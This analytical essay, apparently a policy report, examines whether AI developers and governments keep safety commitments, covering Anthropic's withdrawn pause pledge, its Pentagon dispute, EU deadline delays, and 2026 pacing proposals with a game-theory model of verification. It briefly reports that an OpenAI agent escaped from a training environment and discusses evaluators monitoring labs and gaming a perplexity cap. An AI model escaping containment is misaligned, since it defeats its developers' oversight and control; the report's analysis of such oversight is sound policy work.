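Some laws now require developers to have safety frameworks, so a company that weakens its framework might also weaken its legal duties. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that under the EU's code of practice, a developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable using its own framework. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate document, which may limit the effect of the February change.

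It is unclear whether legislators trust Anthropic less as a result. Its dispute with the Pentagon was also affecting its standing with the government, and even Mowshowitz gave it credit for standing up for its principles in that dispute. Karnofsky thought the change would show regulators that companies will not put safety above everything else and that governments cannot leave safety to them. A legislator who accepts this has more reason to pass a law, even without trusting Anthropic. Lost credibility could therefore help Anthropic get the regulation it asks for while making its voluntary promises worth less.

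There is no sign of a significant loss of customers. Since the rewrite, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG has announced an alliance that makes Anthropic's models available to its more than 276,000 employees. One contract proves little about customers in general, but it is what one would expect if businesses choose a model for its abilities and price. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, Anthropic's withdrawal of a promise to pause gives KPMG no reason to expect that it will also fail to deliver its software. A pause might also have delayed the products KPMG wanted.

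### The November statement and the share offering

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, led a public campaign against Anthropic called *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, of using its image of safety to court investors, employees and the public, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

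More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, also signed, although he campaigns for faster AI development.

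These signatures are a poor measure of how much trust Anthropic lost in February. Weakened pledges are one of several complaints in the statement, and a person could have signed because of any of them. Some signatories had criticized the AI industry for years, and others run companies that might benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered. Nobody asked the signatories what they thought of the company before the rewrite. The organizers also timed the statement for the share offering, so its date is weak evidence of when opinions changed.

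Anthropic announced the February change, published its reasons and let its staff debate it, and Time and The Wall Street Journal both covered it, so the word "quietly" does not fit it well. The word may better suit some smaller revisions, such as July's narrower definition of a highly capable model, a technical change that Anthropic recorded in the list of changes at the back of the policy.

The next day, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest first sale of shares on record. The broken promise plainly did not keep investors away. It may still have lowered the share price, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had kept the promise. The price also reflected everything else that had happened in the previous nine months, including the growth of the business and general enthusiasm for AI.

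It is also unclear whether the withdrawal should have raised or lowered Anthropic's share price. As with a dropped climate pledge, shareholders might dislike the broken promise but welcome the company no longer having to stop work at an inconvenient moment. Researchers cannot measure the immediate reaction as they did for climate pledges, because Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on a stock exchange in February.

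### Goals met and a model delayed

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could regain trust by following through on its new policy. Anthropic has met some of its published safety goals, including two by early April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, by comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders it had offered rewards.

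Anthropic deserves some credit for meeting these goals, since it had said it was only moderately confident of reaching the October one. But it had chosen goals it considered achievable, and it could meet them without falling behind a rival. By Guzman's reasoning, meeting them provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would keep a promise that required it to fall behind.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Nolan described this as a delay to the model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described it as a delay to the release. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security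 work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought the delay would do the company little harm or even help it, but the rise cannot be attributed to the delay alone. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed legislation, and rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

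In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. A six-week delay is probably too short to meet that test, though an extension in January might. The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without an agreement requiring it to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise to slow down, because the company chose the delay's timing and length and can end it at any time.

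## Governments that reversed their AI commitments

A government can often change its own AI policy as freely as a company can rewrite its safety framework. It can also leave an international body, which may let down members who counted on its money or cooperation, or decline to sign a new statement, which breaks no commitment. All three can look like backing out of AI safety, but they give other governments and companies different reasons for distrust.

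### The American executive order and the companies' pledges

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so a successor can cancel it with a signature, and Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal this one. By Guzman's reasoning, observers should have learned little from the revocation about whether the United States keeps its commitments, though they did learn that the new administration wanted a different AI policy.

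The revocation did not cancel the pledges companies had made to the Biden White House, because those were the companies' own promises and not part of the order. The pledges expire once regulation replaces them, but the White House text doesn't specify whose regulations would count. A company could argue that laws in California, New York or the European Union have already replaced its pledges, but some pledges, such as the one to develop AI to help with climate change and cancer detection, have no obvious counterpart in safety law. The officials who had collected the pledges also left office in January 2025, so a company that quietly stopped keeping its pledges had less reason to expect the federal government to complain.

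Companies still make promises to the US government, as six did in the September 2026 accord with Trump. These promises are weak evidence that the companies trust the government, since a company can promise to audit itself without relying on any promise from the government in return.

### Refusing to sign in Paris

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, which ended with a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, including China's, among the signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons.

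The United States gave no formal explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). His priorities included keeping American AI ahead and avoiding excessive regulation. Newsday reported that he also criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology firms.

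Britain complained that the statement was too vague. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, which supports its claim that it objected to the text and not to cooperation.

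Neither refusal cancelled anything the two governments had agreed to at earlier summits. Helfer's defence of open withdrawal also fits a government that refuses to sign a text it does not mean to follow, since refusing may show that it takes its signature seriously. The fact-checking charity Full Fact was more critical, warning in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. Full Fact made this prediction on the day of the refusal, when it was also pressing the government to act on AI-generated misinformation. The warning concerned Britain's standing as a leader rather than whether others believe it will keep a promise it has signed.

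The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi a year after Paris. ThePrint (2026) listed 88 countries that endorsed it, including China and Russia. Frontier AI companies endorsed a separate set of voluntary commitments there, according to Fortune (2026). If other governments had lost trust in either country after Paris, that did not stop them from signing a declaration with both.

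But this was an easy test. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the text as a set of voluntary principles, and a country could endorse those without depending on American or British conduct. The declaration's emphasis on economic growth and wider access to AI may not be a concession to Washington, because the move away from safety had begun before the American refusal. The organisers of the Paris summit had dropped "safety" from the event's title before Vance spoke.

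### The 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that these bodies operated contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 66 organizations, none of them devoted to AI. The closest are the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Two bodies that matter more for AI are not on the list: the OECD, whose AI principles many governments have adopted, and the International Telecommunication Union, the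 UN agency that sets technical standards for communications. The United States could still withdraw from them, since Trump wrote that his review was continuing.

The order was also less of a break than one might assume from the number of organisations listed. In an analysis published by the UN University, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas pointed out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of them are on the list. The United States cannot strictly leave some of the other bodies on the list, such as the UN University, because they have no member states. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas thought some of the withdrawals might never happen and a later administration might rejoin some of the bodies.

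India's response helps test whether the departures harmed cooperation on AI. One of the 66 is the International Solar Alliance, which India founded with France and hosts. In February, at the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of computer chips and counter China's AI efforts. Fortune described this as a sign of warming relations after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil. Schmidt's findings imply that India should instead have become less willing to join new agreements with the United States, because it was a fellow member of a body the Americans had renounced.

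India evidently valued access to chips and better relations with Washington more than the solar alliance. Press, like Downs and Jones, would expect this, because the pressures that led the United States to leave the alliance have little to do with its reasons for keeping a promise about chips. Still, one case cannot overturn a statistical result, and India might have joined sooner or on better terms if the United States had not withdrawn.

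When a dissatisfied state leaves an international body, the remaining members may also find it easier to agree. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggested that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have helped the other members agree on a pandemic treaty, although the treaty might then cover fewer countries. Governments negotiating about AI would gain less if the United States were absent, because so many of the leading developers are American and would be outside the agreement.

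### Europe's later deadlines

The European Union changed its AI rules through a slower, more public process. Its AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, as Euronews (2025) reported, and the EU's governments gave the delay their final approval on 29 June 2026.

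The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Requirements now apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

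The amendments therefore delayed the requirements for stand-alone systems by 16 months. They also tightened the Act by banning some additional AI practices. The high-risk requirements are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and those rules matter more to frontier developers.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This resembles an excusable exit in the Bayesian example, because even a reliable legislature might postpone rules that companies did not yet know how to follow. The excuse is weaker if the EU could have prevented the problem. The EU had set the original deadline, and the standards bodies were working at the Commission's request.

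The delay probably affected companies' trust in EU deadlines more than other governments' trust in the EU. Companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little over those that waited, so both have some reason to wait next time. This effect is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured whether companies are preparing more slowly for December 2027. No foreign government is known to have refused an AI agreement with the EU because of the delay, and none had an obvious grievance, since the Act was never a promise to other governments.

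### Britain's promised AI law

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. A year later it had not introduced a bill. In her letter explaining the refusal at Paris, Twycross also wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and was still refining its proposals.

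An ambition of this kind is not quite a commitment and has no deadline, so other governments would find it hard to tell whether or when Britain had gone back on its word. Twycross also wrote that any law must fit within a broader global approach to AI security. If Britain is waiting for others to agree on that approach, and they are waiting to see what Britain will require of its own companies, the promise will not help either side. This could hinder the AI compact that Britain has since proposed to the G20.

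### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, is better evidence about whether companies can rely on terms they have agreed with a government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

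That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

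The government argued that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model in the middle of a war. He said the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.

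Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation in question, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

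Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling, a 2–1 decision by a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Question | California court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, under a law about sabotage by an "adversary" | Yes, under a broader 2018 law that does not require a bad motive |
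| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the designation | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be good. It also reasoned that the lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one.

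On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

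The Pentagon demanded new terms and punished the company for refusing them. It does not appear to have broken the existing terms by using Claude for either prohibited purpose, so the case is closer to the survey scenario in which China pressed Vietnam to reopen a settled deal. Any customer may ask for new terms and go elsewhere if refused, and even the California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But Hegseth's order went much further than ending a contract. A company that agrees terms with the Pentagon now has to consider what it might lose by insisting on them later.

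Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The threat could also affect agreements between AI developers. If two developers promised each other to keep their models out of some military use, the Pentagon could exclude either one for keeping that promise.

The episode also shows that a government may object to a company because its promises are credible. Michael complained that Anthropic insisted on its restrictions. None of the reasons the courts quoted from his memo concerned the pause commitment, which Anthropic withdrew the day Hegseth met Amodei.

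### How other companies responded to the Pentagon

In April, four technology trade associations told the appeals court that the consequences had been swift, with "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". Their brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), predicted that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. After the September ruling, CCIA, one of the four, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling created uncertainty for companies that want to work with the military.

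Contractors had to drop Anthropic to obey the order, so the terminated contracts are not evidence that companies trusted the government less. Contractors also had trouble working out what the order meant. Hegseth had banned all commercial activity with Anthropic, but *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A loss of trust would show up in what companies did voluntarily, such as no longer bidding for defence work or demanding stronger protections in their contracts. The associations predicted something like this, but they gave no figures and were arguing for one side.

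Some of the early behaviour suggests that AI companies were still willing to make agreements with the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, even though it had just seen what happened to a supplier that insisted on its terms. Anthropic also kept working with the government. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. In April Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos, a powerful new model with cybersecurity uses, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The California judge thought this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

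These companies may still trust the government less, but it is much harder to avoid dealing with an unreliable government than with an unreliable rival. The Pentagon is a very large customer, and the government can regulate or punish an AI developer whether or not the developer sells to it.

### Blaming the administration or the state

Hardly any foreign official has said publicly whether the American reversals reflect badly on Trump or on the United States. The trade associations blame both in their brief, which is the clearest statement from any partner. They complain mostly about "the Administration's actions", but they also argue that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security designation, the system Congress built for government purchasing "protects no one". This resembles Brewster's case in which observers blame the American system and not only the president. A new president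 could lift the designation, but if the appeals court's reading of the law stands, every later Secretary will have the same power.

A change of leader explains the European and British cases less well. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025. The British government that declined to sign in Paris had also promised the AI law, although it was the previous Conservative government that had led on AI safety and hosted the first summit in 2023. Anyone who lost faith in European deadlines or British plans would have little reason to expect a new leader to make them more reliable.

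The legal form of an American commitment may matter more than the president's character. Within 15 months of the 2023 executive order on AI, a new president with opposite views had taken office, and he needed only a signature to cancel his predecessor's policy. The EU needed about eight months and the agreement of its Parliament and member governments to move a deadline, and companies and foreign governments could follow that process and prepare for the result. A partner that worries about the next American president, as Iran did in the nuclear talks, therefore has good reason to ask for an act of Congress, which a president cannot revoke alone.

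## What the AI agreements proposed in late 2026 ask others to trust

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI developers said within a single day that AI development should slow down. Whether they can slow down together depends on how much each trusts the others to keep to a limit, and several of their companies had recently weakened promises to hold back.

### What the chief executives called for

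Amodei (2026) made the first proposal on 12 September, setting out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

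Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, though it also asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, is milder than the pause Anthropic once promised. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

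The other three replied within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that Amodei was right, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Huamani and Chan reported that Altman also promised to copy the first step, and in November OpenAI let four outside organisations evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too. The two rivals made the same promise and started to carry it out within about two months, with no contract between them. It was one of the easier promises to keep, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing the development of its models.

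A pact to slow down is harder, and Altman hinted at one. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that when Altman was asked why he did not meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to come up with a plan, he said he thought it would happen. He had told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other developers, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

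### The accord of 29 September

The companies did sign a different kind of agreement that month, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as President Trump and senior executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The agreement's central principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises to monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, ensure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways, and assign an internal team to check that these controls work. The agreement also provides for independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitments in its title as "morally binding".

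None of these terms limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Londono (2026) was more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He considered the accord a positive step towards self-regulation, although it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

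A company gives up much less by maintaining good internal controls than by stopping while a competitor carries on, so keeping these promises gives its rivals little evidence about how it would behave under a speed limit.

The accord also showed what the US government was willing to support. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei's second step needs more government support than that. He wrote that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally challenging and would require the government's help, a reference to the antitrust laws that restrict agreements between rivals.

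### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with measuring them

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before moving past a threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and later limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

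OpenAI wants common rules because careful developers would otherwise fall behind, the same reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pause commitment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company called the pause "a real competitive cost".

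Constantin also noted that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on a personal blog, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would put a real burden of proof on developers. But until someone sets the first limit, no developer can break it, and the proposal gives rivals nothing to rely on.

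OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a few days earlier and published the company's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Because the disclosure put OpenAI at some disadvantage, it is better evidence of good faith than the statements of 12 September.

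Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its equivalent figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, described Pachocki's idea as one that each developer could adopt individually, by committing not to cross a common limit until the developer's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

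Kaplan had doubts about basing such a limit on perplexity. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, so it doesn't reflect anything the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. A cap would be easy to game and would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Models may improve considerably under a perplexity cap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models with the same perplexity over time, using models whose weights anyone can download. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading developers, a year under a cap would bring about as much progress as six ordinary months, and possibly as much as nine. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially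 once a cap gave developers a reason to look for improvements that don't lower perplexity. A developer could pull ahead of its rivals without breaking the agreement.

| Proposal or pledge | Who has a duty | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows exit or breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, joined by OpenAI | Nothing, the access is continuous | The evaluators | Each company can end its own commitment |
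| Amodei's limits on pace, September and November | Nobody yet | A rate of progress still to be set | Evaluators, with government support | Depends on a law that does not yet exist |
| Joint Commitment, 29 September | Six companies, each for its own models | Training or deploying a model | Internal teams and independent auditors | No legal penalty, since the accord is voluntary |
| OpenAI's limits, 30 November | Nobody yet, though OpenAI wants every frontier developer to join | Reaching a capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

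### Whether earlier retreats affected the response

Amodei's rivals showed little sign in their public replies of holding Anthropic's past against it. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his direction in the posts that Berkowitz quoted, without mentioning the pause commitment. This is weak evidence of trust, because their endorsements didn't commit them to anything. Altman and Hassabis also had reason to avoid the subject, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their own frameworks.

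David Sacks, a former Trump official, questioned the sincerity of OpenAI and Anthropic. He dared them to slow down without waiting for the government and added, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." Sacks suspected them because of what they stood to gain from regulation, so his doubt fits Press's theory, in which observers look at present interests, better than it fits a theory of reputation.

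Verification is the most prominent part of Amodei's plan. Even two developers with spotless records would need some way of checking, because neither can see the other's training runs, so its prominence is weak evidence that rivals no longer take one another's word. Amodei also offered the evaluators himself and wanted all his competitors to accept them. Helfer expected partners to demand extra assurances from a state with a poor record, and stronger evidence of a damaged reputation would be a rival demanding more from Anthropic than from a developer that had kept its promises. The replies of 12 September contain no such demand.

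Mowshowitz predicted in the spring that Anthropic's withdrawal would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's pause in September counts somewhat against this, although the company was reacting to its own accident. The exchange of perplexity figures also counts against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thanked OpenAI for its figures and said it had shared more than Anthropic, which published its own within the week. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic's, regardless of what each company thought of the other's record.

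By then, members of Congress were pressing for legislation, which Berkowitz attributed to the approaching elections and public alarm about AI. They may also have noticed that voluntary pledges had not lasted, but he did not report that as a reason.

### Two developers and one limit

Downs and Jones argued that a party that leaves one agreement is likely to leave others that the same pressure makes hard to keep. Competition put pressure on Anthropic's pause commitment, and a joint limit would change that pressure. An example with invented figures illustrates by how much.

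Two developers, A and B, can each keep to a speed limit or race. The table gives their gains in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected harm from accidents.

| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −10, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets −10 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If A has promised to hold back alone and B races, A gets −10 by keeping the promise and 3 by racing, so keeping it leaves A worse off by 13. If both have agreed to the limit and B keeps to it, A gets 6 by doing the same and 8 by racing, so keeping the promise leaves A worse off by only 2. A developer that withdrew when it was losing 13 might well accept losing 2. On these figures, B should not use A's earlier withdrawal to predict what A will do under a joint limit.

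All this assumes that each can tell what the other is doing. If A cannot, it may be holding back alone without knowing it, and the old cost returns. Let *q* be the chance, in A's view, that B will keep its word. If A refuses to sign, both race and A gets 3. Signing is the better choice if:

6*q* − 10(1 − *q*) ≥ 3, which means *q* ≥ 13/16, or about 81%

With the figures from the earlier Bayesian example, A would sign with a partner that had not dropped a promise (84.5%), would only just sign with one that had dropped a promise in hard circumstances (82%), and would refuse one that had dropped a promise for no apparent reason (68%). Without any checking, the reason a rival gave for dropping its last promise could decide whether the agreement happens.

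Suppose next that evaluators would catch B racing 80% of the time, and early enough for A to start racing too. If B cheats, A now gets 3 when they catch it and −10 when they do not, an average of 0.4. Signing is the better choice if:

6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) ≥ 3, which means *q* ≥ 2.6/5.6, or about 46%

Even the partner with the unexplained break now qualifies. If the evaluators caught cheating only half the time, the required figure would be about 68%, and that partner would be borderline.

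Checking also changes B's calculation. B gets 6 by keeping to the limit. If it cheats, it gets 8 if nobody notices and 3 if the evaluators catch it, since A then races as well. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth 8 − 5*p* on average, which is less than 6 once *p* exceeds 40%. The evaluators therefore do not have to catch every violation, but they do have to report quickly, because a report that reaches A a year later does not prevent the −10.

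The example leaves out false alarms. If evaluators wrongly reported that B was racing, A would race in response, ending an agreement that both had kept. The example also leaves out developers that have not signed. Musk's company, Google and Meta would all have to join before domestic competition stopped being a reason to leave, and Chinese developers would still be outside the agreement.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

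A conditional commitment never requires a developer to hold back when it knows that others are racing. Anthropic's current framework, for example, obliges the company to match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with highly capable models has strong ones.

A condition that every competitor must meet is fragile, though. If four competitors each have an independent 90% chance of meeting it, all four will do so only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so about one time in three the duty lapses because someone else failed. A developer also can't tell whether the condition holds unless it knows what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know. Conditions reduce how much trust a promise requires, but a conditional promise needs as much inspection as an unconditional pact.

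Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan described it, each developer adopts the common limits on its own rather than through a joint contract, which might make antitrust trouble less likely. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses AI safety. But the first developer to adopt such a limit, like A when it holds back alone, can only hope that others will follow.

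### Notice before leaving

In the two-developer example, if B has to give six months' notice before leaving, A can prepare to start racing on the same day as B, and both end up with 3. This protects A only against a rival that leaves openly, because a developer that means to cheat will not give notice.

The published outlines of the autumn proposals include no notice period, and the companies' own rules also fall short of one. In *our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but it could keep that promise by explaining a change on the day it happens.

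### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Huamani and Chan proposed that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The banking comparison is only partly right, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could ask them to leave.

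Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators from several organisations would monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. The figures on computing power may be the most useful to a rival, because a large training run would be hard to hide from someone who could see where the computing power went.

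Anthropic expects its measurements to change if developers coordinate on pacing, so those measurements could also show whether an agreement was having any effect. They would work best alongside a limit on perplexity, because a developer that moved its effort into reinforcement learning would also have to move computing power there.

Trust between rivals depends on whom the evaluators tell. An evaluator who reports problems only to a company's board may make that company's models safer without reassuring any competitor. In the example, A benefits from inspection only because it learns of B's cheating in time to respond. A pact would therefore have to give evaluators the right to warn the other parties quickly, without revealing the trade secrets they had seen. Companies already have some reason to accept a risk of this kind, as the exchange of perplexity figures showed.

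### What the law does when a developer rewrites its framework

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now attach penalties to some of the promises that used to be voluntary.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

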